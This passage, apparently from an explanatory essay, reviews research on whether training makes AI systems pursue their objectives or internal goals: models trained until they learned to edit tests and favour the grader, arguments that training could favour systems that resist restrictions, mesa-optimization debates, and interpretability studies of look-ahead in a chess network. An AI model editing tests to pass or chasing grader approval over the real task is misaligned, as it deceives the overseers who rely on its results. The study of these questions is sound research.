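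Højmark and colleagues then compared two open models with versions that Redwood Research, a safety organization, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to edit the tests. In a test of one style of code on short tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the trained models had probably learned something broader than how to edit tests.

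The method has weaknesses. The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on the documents also produces a new model, which may differ from the original in more than its beliefs. The team checked the method on models they had deliberately trained to please one authority. It usually identified the right authority, but the model trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly on three of four sets of tasks. Early versions of o3 broke fewer promises after training on either set of documents, possibly because both sets drew attention to honesty.

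Even so, the late version's results are a serious problem for the view that reinforcement learning leaves models indifferent to reward. When this version believed that the grader wanted honesty and OpenAI's leadership wanted the task done, it usually kept its promise and left the task unfinished. That is close to choosing reward over task completion, as in Turner's test, although the experiment did not show the model trying to alter the reward signal. It also did not establish whether the model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

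The experiment also doesn't show that the model searches. A model could estimate what the grader will reward and follow a learned rule for producing it, without comparing plans. But the result shows that a trained model's beliefs about the grader can control its choices.

### The Objective Satisfaction Assumption

Maier and colleagues question the same inheritance from the side of learning theory. They call the belief that training yields a model which satisfies its objective the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, and define it very strictly:

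f_trained ∈ argmin over all functions f of L(f)

L is the average loss over the situations the model will meet in use, and the assumption holds only if no function whatsoever would have a lower loss. They divide the shortfall into three parts:

L(trained) − L(best possible) = optimization error + estimation error + approximation error

Approximation error arises because the network may be unable to produce the best function with any setting of its weights. Estimation error arises because training uses a limited sample of situations. Optimization error arises because the training program stops before it has found the best weights for that sample.

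We can calculate these three errors for the earlier square root example. Suppose the inputs in use are spread evenly between 1 and 9 and the loss is the squared error. The best function is the square root, with a loss of zero. The best straight line has a loss of about 0.0047, which is the approximation error. The line fitted to the three solved cases, y = 0.857 + 0.245x, adds an estimation error of about 0.0075. Stopping training early, at y = 0.8 + 0.25x, would add an optimization error of about 0.0069, for a total loss of about 0.019.

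Maier and colleagues treat all three errors as nonnegative, but the optimization error can be negative when measured on the situations in use. If training had stopped at y = 0.95 + 0.24x, that line would have fitted the three cases worse but done better between 1 and 9, giving an optimization error of about −0.0072. Developers often stop training early for this reason. The assumption still fails, because the total error cannot be negative and will almost never be exactly zero.

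But the definition is so strict that it is unremarkable when the assumption fails. It fails for a classifier that mislabels one photograph in a billion, and also for the straight line, which has no goal. We can't tell from the size of the error whether the system pursues something else.

The rest of their argument runs from this failure to loss of control. The objective that developers write down is itself only a stand-in for what they want, so

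ξ = M − G

where M is the measured score, G is how well the system serves the developers' real intention, and ξ is the discrepancy. Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For instance, one delivery network in a thousand might trigger a fault in the firm's clock that makes its vans look impossibly fast. If the firm tries 10 networks and keeps the one with the best recorded time, there is about a 1% chance that it will keep a faulty one. If it tries 10,000, it almost certainly will.

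Whether this harms G depends on how common very large values of ξ are compared with very large values of G. Maier and colleagues cite proofs that, for particular families of distributions, harder optimization can remain useful, become useless or make G steadily worse. They consider the harmful case a plausible default for general-purpose AI because a score leaves so much unmeasured. They also say that nobody can know the relevant distributions in advance. This uncertainty is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't make the harmful case likely.

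The final step of Maier and colleagues' argument requires an agent. They argue that training favours systems that stay in operation and resist restrictions, because such systems score higher. This would be true of training tasks where resistance raises the score, but a classifier never gets an opportunity to resist. They accept that the step depends on instrumental convergence in increasingly agentic systems, so the three errors do not establish premise 2 of the catastrophe argument. They recommend firmly limiting optimization, for example by stopping training early. That would deliberately increase one of the errors their argument began with, which confirms that falling short of the objective is not always dangerous.

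### A different goal, no single goal, or a bad habit

A system that fails to inherit the objective it was trained on may have acquired a different goal. If a flood closed the shortest road, the delivery network that minimized distance would find the next shortest, even if a longer road was quicker. It would competently pursue the wrong goal even in unfamiliar conditions, which is the kind of failure that premise 3 depends on.

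A system may also have no single goal. People want food, company, comfort and their children's success, and the balance varies with the situation. In Højmark and colleagues' account, a model may similarly seek reward on programming tasks but not in ordinary conversation. Maier and colleagues note that developers train general-purpose models in several stages with partly conflicting objectives. A system with mixed goals could still do great harm in some situations, but an argument that assumes it will maximize one thing everywhere does not apply to it.

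The third possibility is that the system has learned only an imperfect habit. Maier and colleagues give the example of an image network that has learned to associate insects with leaves and fails when an insect appears against an unusual background. Such a network may make serious mistakes, but it won't look for another way to make them if someone removes the leaves.

A single test often can't distinguish a learned goal from a habit. In a well-known experiment that Højmark and colleagues mention, an agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned instead to run to the right through the level. It might have acquired the goal of reaching the right-hand end, or only the habit of moving right. Researchers could block its way with a wall, leaving only an unfamiliar route that starts to the left. If the agent took that route, it would have more than a habit of moving right.

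## Why training might produce systems that search

If developers want an agent that can get round unfamiliar walls, they can build a route planner into it. The bridging premise is that long training on varied and difficult tasks would probably give a network this kind of planning ability without anyone designing it. Hubinger and colleagues listed conditions that make this outcome, which they call mesa-optimization, more or less likely. Their reasons are theoretical, because in 2019 they expected it mainly in systems more advanced than any that existed.

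### A grid with 10^30 layouts

Take a grid of ten by ten cells in which each cell is either open or walled. It has 2^100 possible layouts, about 1.3 × 10^30. A network receives a layout and has to find a way from the bottom left corner to the top right. It can't rely on a table with a stored route for each layout, because even a network with a trillion weights would have more than 10^18 layouts per weight. A program that fits on a page can handle them all:

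1. Write 0 in the goal cell.
2. Write 1 in every open cell next to the goal, then 2 in every unmarked open cell next to a 1, and continue until there are no cells left to mark.
3. From the start, keep moving to the neighbouring cell with the lowest number.

If the start has no number, there is no route. Otherwise the program finds a shortest one. This is a search because at each step the program scores the available moves by their distance from the goal and picks the best.

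The number of possible layouts rules out a lookup table, but it doesn't show that a network that solves new layouts is searching. A walker who starts with her right hand on the outer wall and never lets go will also reach the goal whenever a route exists, because the start and goal are both corners on the outer edge. She never compares two routes, though she may make long detours. If the network has to find the shortest route, her rule isn't enough, but a large set of learned heuristics, such as heading for the goal and avoiding dead ends of familiar shapes, might come close.

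### What favours search

Hubinger and colleagues give most weight to varied environments. Training has to find heuristics that work in every situation the network will meet, whereas a searching system only has to work out the best action for the situation it is in. They illustrate this with a toy model. P is the effort, in bits, that training applies to the network. N is the number of situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. The trained system adds x bits by its own search in each situation, and f(x) is the effort that training must spend to build a searcher that strong. Each situation then gets

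(P − f(x)) ÷ N + x

Under the model's assumptions, training settles on the x that maximizes this total. The two meanings of "optimization power" have separate variables, P for effort and x for capacity.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that P is 1,000 and f(x) is 10x². With only one situation, search adds almost nothing. With 100 situations, a network without search gets 10 bits in each, while one that searches with x = 5 gets (1,000 − 250) ÷ 100 + 5 = 12.5. With 1,000 situations, a network without search gets 1 bit in each, while one that searches gets 10 if all the training effort goes into building the search.

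The result depends heavily on the assumption that no heuristic works in two situations. Chess positions, for example, have a lot in common, so one heuristic can work in many of them. If the 1,000 situations fall into ten groups, and one set of heuristics serves each group, N is effectively 10 and the best x drops to half a bit. A reader of *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the forum version of the argument, pointed out that f(x) also depends on the environment, because an efficient search needs knowledge of the problem. The person who replied conceded that the model's assumption could hold only roughly. The reader also noted that search generalizes well only if the system can identify its options in the new situation, predict their consequences and judge those consequences accurately.

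Pressure toward simple solutions can also favour search. Training tends to favour simpler functions, partly because developers penalize complicated ones and partly because networks seem to have that bias anyway. A search procedure can be a shorter way to specify a complicated policy. For a long enough maze, a list of every turn takes more space than a general program for finding paths. Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest that training with a strong preference for short descriptions might produce a system that can solve all mazes, even if it was trained on only one.

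They also explain that this pressure may have been stronger in evolution because the brain's design had to be encoded in a limited amount of DNA. Gradient descent has no such limit, so human planning is weaker evidence that neural networks will learn to plan.

A search also needs computation at run time. Suppose each layer of a network extends the numbering in the grid by one cell. Thirty layers would be enough for a direct route between the corners, which takes 18 steps, but not for a layout whose only route winds back and forth for 54. A network that can save intermediate results and return to them has more time to finish. Hubinger and colleagues expected both this kind of memory and larger models, which can represent more kinds of algorithm, to make mesa-optimizers more likely. Reasoning models have such a memory in the text they write.

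The last suggestion is that a system that predicts human behaviour may have to represent how people pursue goals, and might reuse the same machinery to pursue goals itself. This could apply to language models, which learn from text that people wrote, but even a participant who defended the idea in the forum discussion called it pretty speculative.

### What counts against it

Simple rules are enough for some tasks. Perfect play at tic-tac-toe takes only a few, so training on it wouldn't favor search. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that developers might make mesa-optimizers less likely by building many narrow systems instead of a general one. Built-in search could also help, since a network that already works with a tree search, as AlphaZero's does, gains less from developing its own.

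Penalties on running time should have a similar effect. A system that must answer quickly does better with useful heuristics worked out during training. Hubinger and colleagues speculated that the smallest or shallowest circuit that solves a problem can never be a mesa-optimizer. They also observed that, for many models, developers spent vastly more computation on training than on running them, which seemed to favour heuristics.

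Some researchers have suggested that a network that played chess well without built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search internally. A critic replied that a large enough collection of heuristics would be enough. The transformer trained by Ruoss and colleagues has since reached a high rating by judging one move at a time, but this doesn't settle the dispute, because the network could have learned to judge moves through either internal search or heuristics.

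Another participant invented a game in which heuristics don't help. On each turn, a player adds A or B to a string of text, and a program replaces the result with its SHA-256 hash, a scrambled code with no pattern the player could use. After ten turns, the player wins if the code's first bit is 1. Someone who plays by habit will win about half the time. Someone who works out the results of ten different sequences in advance will find a winning one in all but about one in 1,000 games. The critic accepted the example and limited the claim to "realistic" tasks, but had no definition of the term. Whether the work that developers want from AI is more like the hash game or tic-tac-toe is an empirical question.

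### From success to wanting

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reach a similar conclusion in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They infer this from success at difficult tasks, without relying on any particular mechanism. According to *Resources for Chapter 3*, one of the book's online supplements, an AI "wants" something if it behaves as though it does, by reliably steering toward certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting when circumstances change. It need not have feelings.

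Suppose developers train a system on projects that take months. Every project runs into unforeseen trouble, such as a supplier that closes or a design that fails its tests. A system with memorized responses succeeds only if the trouble resembles something in its training. A system that notices the failure, corrects its picture of the situation and finds another way succeeds more often, so training strengthens whatever computations do this. After training on enough different projects, the system keeps working toward a target when something blocks it. Developers can produce this behavior without designing or even intending it, simply by rewarding success on tasks hard enough that no other approach succeeds.

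*The Road to Wanting*, another supplement, compares a driver who has memorized rules such as "sharp left at the gas station" with one who has learned a street map and can plot routes between new places. It also argues that a little planning is useful long before a creature can plan like a human. Brains use a lot of energy, so if extra flexibility had been useless below the human level, a mouse's brain would have stayed the size of a spider's.

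Soares's *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* (2023) calls AI's weakness at long-horizon tasks and its lack of desire-like behaviour "more-or-less the same fact". MIRI likewise describes solving problems over a long time horizon as essentially the same as goal-oriented behaviour.

This reasoning is convincing about behaviour, but partly because of how it defines "wanting". If "wanting" means getting past obstacles to reach an outcome, a system that completes long projects full of obstacles wants something almost by definition. The catastrophe argument also requires the system to have a target of its own that persists when nobody has given it a task. One reader of Soares's essay objected that a system might be very good at answering "Which action would maximize the expected amount of X?" without wanting X, and might answer the same question about Y equally well. A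 navigation program, for example, steers round closed bridges to whatever destination the driver enters. Yudkowsky and Soares would need a separate reason to think that training instils fixed targets as well as the ability to steer.

The animal examples in *The Road to Wanting* are also weaker evidence for planning than for flexibility. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre described a digger wasp that left a dead cricket at the entrance to her burrow while she checked inside. When he moved the cricket a few inches away, she dragged it back and checked the burrow again. He reported repeating this forty times. In another colony, a wasp dragged the cricket straight in after two or three repetitions. *The Road to Wanting* acknowledges that the second wasp may have been following a slightly more flexible set of if-then rules. The same doubt applies to the mouse, whose larger brain could support more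 heuristics as well as more planning.

### A world model without a search

The driver with the street map has a map and a way of finding routes on it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that a sufficiently general agent must have something like the map. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that "world model" has many meanings, including video generators and learned simulators. In the theorem, it means an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

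The theorem assumes a world with a finite number of states and at least two actions, where the agent can see the whole state, can eventually get from any state to any other, and faces probabilities that never change. The agent chooses its actions by a fixed rule from the goal and what has happened so far. Its goals consist of up to n subgoals in sequence, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Anyone who can give the agent goals and observe its choices can then estimate P with

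error ≤ √(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.2, the error is at most about 0.11 when n is 51 and 0.011 when n is 5,001. Agents that can complete longer sequences must therefore contain more accurate models.

The estimates come from the agent's choices between either-or goals. As a simplified example, suppose a drawbridge is down on 70% of mornings, and an agent must choose between two goals for the next ten mornings: the bridge is down on more than k of them, or on at most k. A competent agent chooses "more than k" for every k up to 6, and "at most k" from 7 upwards. An observer can infer from the switch that the probability is about 70%, although the agent never stated it.

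Richens and colleagues also proved that nobody can recover anything about P from an agent that is optimal only for goals it must achieve with its next step. In an experiment in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, they recovered accurate models from agents that failed completely at some goals, if the agents did well on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state and to less general agents.

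But Richens and colleagues say they have proved only that the agent's policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Their theorem covers any policy that meets the conditions, whatever produced it. If the delivery firm could print an impossibly large booklet with the right choice for every either-or goal, the theorem would apply to the booklet too. A reader could work out the drawbridge's probability from the entries, yet the booklet would never predict or compare anything. The result supports part of the argument from success to wanting, because long tasks require knowledge of how the world behaves. It does not settle whether a trained network also searches through that knowledge.

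### Why gradient descent might prefer heuristics

Ivan Vendrov disputes the argument from simplicity in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022). By "search" he means evaluating multiple candidates and returning the best. He accepts that a search is often the shortest program for a task, but a short program can take a very long time to run. For instance, one can sort a list by shuffling it at random until it is in order. Hardly any sorting program is shorter, but ten items would take about 3.6 million shuffles on average.

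A network trained by gradient descent has a fixed budget of computation and memory. Vendrov imagines one with at most 50 steps in sequence, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes for intermediate results. If the network uses some of this budget to examine bad options, it has less left for producing a better answer directly. He doubts that training's bias toward simplicity is strong enough to outweigh this disadvantage, but thinks a network might well learn to search in domains with few regularities to exploit, such as randomized mazes. His argument doesn't rule out networks that steer toward a represented goal without comparing candidates, as a thermostat does.

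John Wentworth replied that Vendrov had too narrow an idea of search. A program planning a route from Los Angeles to Seattle solves smaller problems, such as getting to Sacramento or Portland, and uses straight-line distance to decide which to work on, rather than listing complete routes and discarding the bad ones. The same distance rule helps with almost any destination, and the same procedure can solve both the whole problem and its parts. A network could therefore store one general procedure more compactly than many special ones. This makes search less demanding than Vendrov had in mind, but the procedure still has to fit into a limited number of steps. The two also disagree about what "search" means. Wentworth uses "general-purpose search" for any process that takes a goal from a wide range and returns a plan for it, however it does so.

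Even if a complete search would be worthwhile, gradient descent has to reach it through small improvements. Hubinger and colleagues call this reachability, and they warn that a large part of the algorithm may have to be in place before it improves the network's score. In the grid, if a network must choose its first move from the corner opposite the goal, numbering only the five rings of cells nearest the goal doesn't help, because the start is at least 18 steps away. But if training also includes starting points close to the goal, each extra ring helps with a few more cases, and gradient descent can extend the search gradually. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a little planning helps is plausible when training includes these closer starting points, but not when the network always starts in the far corner. And if amortised answers are already good, adding a search may improve the score too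 little to matter.

### What researchers could find inside

Both sides expect a capable network to represent its surroundings, so using a probe to read the positions of walls or chess pieces from its activations doesn't support either side. If training has produced a search, researchers should find that the network represents several possible actions, the consequences of each, and the values it uses to compare them. Changing one of those values should change the choice, just as changing a number in the grid would change the program's route. If the search is as general as Wentworth suggests, replacing the represented goal should change the whole plan.

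If Vendrov is right, researchers should mostly find many pattern detectors, each favouring some action, and no stage that compares alternatives by their predicted results. Disabling one detector would impair performance only in the cases it covers. Evidence of search in a language model writing ordinary prose would count against his view more than evidence of search in a network trained on random mazes, where he expects it.

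Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is harder to test this way, because a network that steered round new obstacles by some unfamiliar mechanism would fit it as well as one that used an explicit tree of options. Finding that a system that reliably completed long, unfamiliar projects ran entirely on narrow detectors would count against the argument.

Researchers may also find something that neither side described. *Searching for Search* (2022) acknowledges that researchers had little idea which algorithms to expect in neural networks, or even what should count as search. A network might look ahead along a single line of play without considering alternatives. It might have broad abilities but, like most people, no single objective for researchers to locate. Or it might use heuristics on easy inputs and search only on hard ones, so a study of easy inputs would miss the search.

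## Look-ahead inside a chess network

The Leela Chess Zero network learned from the results of tree search, but it also plays well without search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined a version with 15 layers and 109 million weights, which reaches a rating above 2600 on Lichess while choosing each move in a single forward pass. They investigated whether it relies only on heuristics or also uses look-ahead. They define look-ahead as representing particular moves the network is likely to make later, with these representations affecting its current move.

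The network is easier to inspect than a language model because it processes a chessboard as 64 separate squares. In every layer, each square has its own list of 768 numbers, called its activations. The score for a move depends only on the final activations of two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store future moves on the squares those moves involve.

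### Reading, replacing and deleting activations

Researchers have several ways to connect a network's activations with its behaviour, and a toy version of the delivery firm's network shows how they differ. Suppose it calculates three intermediate numbers, a, b and c. The first, a, is 1 if the bridge is open and 0 if it is closed. The second, b, is 1 if it is raining and 0 if it is dry. The third, c, is a copy of a that no later layer uses. The score for the bridge route is 3a − b. On a dry day with the bridge open, a and c are 1, b is 0, and the score is 3.

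A probe, a small model trained to read information from activations, could predict the state of the bridge perfectly from either a or c. Its success therefore shows that the network contains the information, but not that the network uses it. A probe may also compute some of the information itself, so researchers often train the same probe on a network with random weights for comparison.

Activation patching tests whether the output depends on an activation. The researcher runs the network on one input with the bridge open and on another with it closed, then repeats the first run with one activation copied from the second. Copying activation c leaves the score at 3, but copying activation a lowers it to 0.

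Ablation removes part of the calculation, usually by setting it to zero, and needs no second input. In this example, setting a to zero has the same effect as patching it. But if the network recorded an open bridge as 2 and a closed one as 1, zero would mean neither. The score would still change, but the result would be harder to interpret because a is never zero when the network runs normally.

### What happened on 22,500 puzzles

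Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning first move and a known best line. They discarded every puzzle a smaller, weaker Leela network could solve, because simple heuristics might be enough to solve it. They also discarded puzzles the main network got wrong, because it might have been following some other line. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

In one of these, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and a white rook then gives checkmate on h4. Each player's turn counts as a move in the study, so the rook's move is the third. Below, "the reply" means the pawn's capture and "the follow-up" means the rook's move.

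For patching, each puzzle needed a second board that differed slightly, for instance by one added or missing piece. Jenner and colleagues chose changes that had a large effect on the main network's preferred move but little effect on the weaker network's output. This directed the test at whatever the main network did better than the weaker one. They then patched one square in one layer at a time and recorded the change in the log-odds of the right move:

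log-odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

Here p is the probability that the network gives the move. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0.

In the early layers, the most important square was the one Jenner and colleagues had changed, and in the last layers it was the landing square of the first move. Both results follow from the network's design. But in the middle layers, the landing square of the follow-up stood out. Patching it in layer 10 lowered the log-odds by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the remaining 61 squares in each puzzle lowered them by only 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50% to about 37%.

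They next looked for the route by which this information reaches the first move. Each layer has 24 attention heads, and each head has a 64 × 64 table of weights that control how much information every square receives from every other. The whole network has about 1.5 million of these weights. In head 12 of layer 12, one weight controls the flow from the follow-up's landing square to the first move's landing square. Zeroing it lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18% or less. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

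Other heads seem to help compute what happens after the follow-up. Jenner and colleagues identified 78 heads whose tables match how a knight, bishop or rook moves. In puzzles with longer lines, they took the heads for the piece that makes the follow-up and blocked information leaving the piece's landing square. They left the connection to its starting square intact so the network could still represent the move. The log-odds of the right first move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, made little difference.

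Finally, they trained a probe to predict the landing square of the network's follow-up move, given the activations and the landing square of its first move. After layer 12, the probe was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights. The activations therefore contain information about the network's own move two turns ahead.

In Filan's podcast interview *38.3 - Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* (2024), Jenner said he would be worried about any claim about the network's workings based on the probe alone. Subtracting the direction the probe found often harmed the network's play, but so did other arbitrary changes to the activations. The patching and ablation results are stronger evidence because they show that particular squares and connections affect the network's choice of move, but calling that effect look-ahead takes some interpretation. Jenner also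 said that the effects were often large but inconsistent, and that some puzzles showed none.

The puzzles are also unusual. They make up 2.5% of the original collection, and in 83% of them the reply lands on the same square as the first move, compared with 47% in the original collection. This is typically because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in puzzles where the two squares differed. Jenner wrote in a forum post, also called *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), that the same mechanisms seemed much rarer in random positions. He added that much of the network's strength comes from making very good decisions in ordinary positions.

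### Longer lines and alternative lines

Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares different lines of play, so they did not claim to have found search. Jenner explains in a post that a network might follow one promising line and, if it turned out badly, choose some safe move without examining where that move led.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the tests to longer lines and to alternatives. One set contained 2,200 puzzles with a best line of seven moves, four by the player and three by the opponent. The probe was less accurate for moves further ahead, and for the seventh move it did only slightly better than a probe on a random network. Patching the landing square of the seventh move usually had a small effect. The network can therefore process some information about the seventh move, but it doesn't reliably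 work through all seven.

The effects also depended on where the moves in the line landed. Patching the landing square of the fifth move had a large effect when the opponent had just captured on the square of the third move and the fifth move landed on a new square. It had very little effect when the fifth move recaptured on the square where the opponent had just moved. Cruz found a similar difference for the third move, which suggests that the network uses related mechanisms at different points in a line. Some mechanisms were specialized, though. Head 12 of layer 12 mattered more in lines that ended in checkmate, while another head in the same layer mattered more in lines that didn't.

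Probes could also decode the opponent's replies, but patching the squares where those replies landed had no significant direct effect unless one of the player's own moves used the same square. The network might represent the replies without using them, like the number c in the toy network. Cruz suggests that it may instead use them indirectly, in ways that patching one square at a time does not reveal.

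For the test of alternatives, Cruz searched more than four million puzzles for positions where the network gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and was at least 70% confident about every later move in both lines. Only 609 puzzles met these and some further conditions. In these puzzles, patching the square where one line's follow-up move lands often made the network more likely to choose the other line's first move.

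The increase alone doesn't prove that the network compares lines. Probabilities have to add up to 100%, so anything that lowers the probability of one move raises that of the rest. Each of the two first moves also seems to owe part of its score to a square that its own line will use two turns later, which is more informative than the increase. If the network scores several candidate moves by what would follow them and picks the one with the highest score, it is doing something close to search. But the output stage of any such chess network scores every legal move, whether or not the scores involve look-ahead. Cruz did not show that the network follows both lines to a final position and evaluates the results.

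Jenner described a more direct check to Filan, though he had tried it on only a few puzzles and never published it. Each position had two ways to start a winning attack. The network's estimate of its chances stayed high when Jenner and his colleagues intervened on one of them, but intervening on both lowered the estimate by more than the separate effects would predict. One would expect this from a network that represents either route as enough to win.

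*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* provides evidence from a newer Leela network by breaking its calculation into features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to a chess idea, such as a square that an enemy rook defends. For each position, the researchers took the 100 features that most influenced each of the two highest-rated moves. The two sets overlapped by about 7% on average, compared with 0.2% for random sets. When the network was confident in its first choice, the overlap was under 2%.

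The paper describes this as parallel reasoning about candidate moves. The result shows that different moves depend on largely different calculations. But the pattern detectors Vendrov expects would also produce little overlap between the calculations, so the result doesn't show that the network compares the consequences of the two moves.

### General look-ahead or long patterns

A reader of Jenner's post suggested that the network had only learned patterns that extend over several moves. In the knight puzzle, for example, it might have learned that a knight move to g6 is often good when the enemy king is on h8, another piece covers g8, and a rook can reach the h-file. With more training it would learn exceptions, such as a black bishop that can drop back to h6 and block the rook, or a black knight that guards h4. Such a network would need information about h4 before choosing the knight move,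 so patching h4 would harm its play just as it would harm the play of a network that looks ahead. On this view, patching can show that the network needs the information, but not how the network arrived at it.

The critic thought generalization was the important difference. A system with a general look-ahead procedure could apply what it had learned about bishops to a defence that never appeared in its training, while a system that relied on patterns would miss it. Jenner replied that there is a continuous range between the two. A network might recognize the knight pattern only on those exact squares, or also in mirror image, or wherever a pawn cannot safely recapture. An extremely general procedure is at the far end of the range. He guessed Leela is somewhere in the middle, and he thought the attention heads were evidence of mechanisms the network uses in many positions.

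The same critic then tested the network on chess compositions, problems invented to be difficult and surprising. The critic collected 193,704 of them from a German association's website, removed those with unusual rules, and checked the solutions with Stockfish. The test used 1,895 problems with only one winning move, including 1,274 in which White could force mate in fewer than ten turns. The network found the right first move in slightly more than half of the problems.

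The network was more successful on longer mates, which people find harder because they have to work out more moves. When it found the right first move of a mating line, its estimated chance of winning was about 40% on average, regardless of the length of the mate, compared with about 30% when it missed the move. A person who had calculated a forced mate would be almost certain of winning. The network's estimate also fell to nearly zero when White had far fewer pieces, even in problems where it had chosen the winning move.

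These are good reasons to doubt that look-ahead accounts for most of the network's success on such problems. In Cruz's count, a mate in two takes three moves and a mate in four takes seven, so anything longer is beyond the limit Cruz found. If look-ahead accounted for most of the success, performance should have fallen as the mates got longer. However, the critic suggested that composers give short problems more surprising first moves because those problems have fewer later moves in which to be clever. The comparison therefore mixes the length of a mate with how natural its first move looks.

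Jenner replied that these problems were probably so hard that the network often found the first move by luck, because the move looked natural for other reasons. If so, there would be no reason to expect the win estimate to rise. His team had tried to exclude such cases by discarding puzzles that the weaker network could solve. The critic had considered doing the same, but expected people to object that the test then used only puzzles chosen to be hard for networks.

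Jenner and the critic disagreed less than their conclusions suggest. Jenner thought it quite plausible that only a small part of Leela's strength comes from look-ahead, and he expected most of its weights to store knowledge and patterns. The critic accepted that the results were consistent with a mixture in which look-ahead occasionally helps, but thought they ruled out a substantial role for deliberate calculation. Jenner thought this conclusion too strong for a test on such an unusual set of problems. Cruz also acknowledged being unable to tell whether the network's behaviour was true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

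The critic proposed an experiment that could better distinguish the two explanations. Developers would train a network to predict both the best move and whether a position leads to a forced mate. They would remove one tactical theme from the mate training data but keep it in the move data. A network that could follow its own predicted moves and judge the final position should still recognize mates that use that theme. Jenner expected the network to succeed if the theme was narrow, and thought success more likely if the two predictions shared most of their calculation, so even a success would be hard to interpret.

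Mészáros and colleagues ran a similar experiment, but their network had not seen extra promoted pieces in training, whereas the earlier one had not seen a tactic. On puzzles with such pieces, it chose Stockfish's preferred move 67.7% of the time, compared with 70.5% on ordinary puzzles. Flexible patterns could explain this result as well as look-ahead could.

A general look-ahead procedure would not be enough to make Leela a mesa-optimizer under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, which also requires an objective represented inside the network. Jenner thought it quite unlikely that Leela has a general search whose goal someone could replace. He also accepted that his results would not show whether the network was "trying" to win or pursuing something else that usually accompanies winning.

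### Solutions that the last layers discard

Sandmann and colleagues studied the same network to see whether its look-ahead determines the move it makes. They found the preferred move after each layer with the logit lens, which leaves out what all later layers would add and passes the activations to the output stage. In a tournament between the layers, playing the moves preferred after the second-to-last layer earned a rating of 1670, while playing the complete network's moves earned 2268. But in many puzzles, the right move was the top choice after some earlier layer, and the complete network preferred a different one.

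Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten" puzzles. They used Jenner and colleagues' filters but selected for forgotten solutions, and found 8,648 puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. They also required the network to assign more than 50% probability to each of the player's remaining moves when given the later positions in the line, so it could finish every line correctly if someone else made the first move. In 45.6% of the puzzles the line ends in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two.

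An earlier layer might have chosen the right move by chance, so Sandmann and colleagues repeated the tests for look-ahead on these puzzles. Patching the follow-up's landing square again had an unusually large effect in the middle to late layers. Zeroing the single attention entry in head 12 of layer 12 again reduced the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Both effects were somewhat smaller than on solved puzzles, where the right move has more probability to lose. A probe identified the follow-up with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the right move was still the top choice after the last attention step and only the final processing step displaced it, which chance can't easily explain.

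The moves that the network played instead suggest a reason. The right line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of forgotten puzzles, but the network chose a quiet move in 68.3% of them, which means a move that neither captures a piece nor gives check. To test whether the network favours safety, Sandmann and colleagues used an older version of Stockfish that gives separate scores for features such as the safety of the king. For each layer they calculated the average effect of its preferred moves on these scores:

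preference = sum over moves of probability × change in the score

If a layer gave 60% to a move that improved king safety by 10 points and 40% to one that reduced it by 5, its preference for king safety would be 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4. The early and middle layers tended to favour threats against the opponent, while the later layers gave increasing weight to protecting the network's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

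Sandmann and colleagues then steered the network by adding a fixed set of numbers to its activations to push its preferences in a chosen direction. They calculated the direction from ordinary positions instead of puzzles. The best version, applied just before the final layer, reduced the weight the network gave to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had previously got wrong and failed 129 that it had previously solved. Steering in random directions was far less effective.

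This is good causal evidence that a preference for safe play helps displace the solutions, but it doesn't prove that steering only uncovers moves the network had already found. With the same change, the network also solved 34.4% of the separate set of puzzles that no layer had solved before. Puzzles often reward sacrifices and direct attacks, so part of the improvement may come from a general push toward aggressive moves. Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't identified exactly how the network implements its preference for safety.

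They did rule out the simple explanation that the training objective itself favoured the wrong moves. They ran the kind of tree search that produces Leela's training targets on each forgotten puzzle, and on average the resulting target gave 93.1% of its weight to the right move. Gradient descent on these positions would therefore have pushed the network toward the solution, but they probably never appeared in training. A preference for safe moves that works well in most games could have carried over to these positions, where it fails. The network falls short of its training objective here, but it has not acquired a clear objective of its own.

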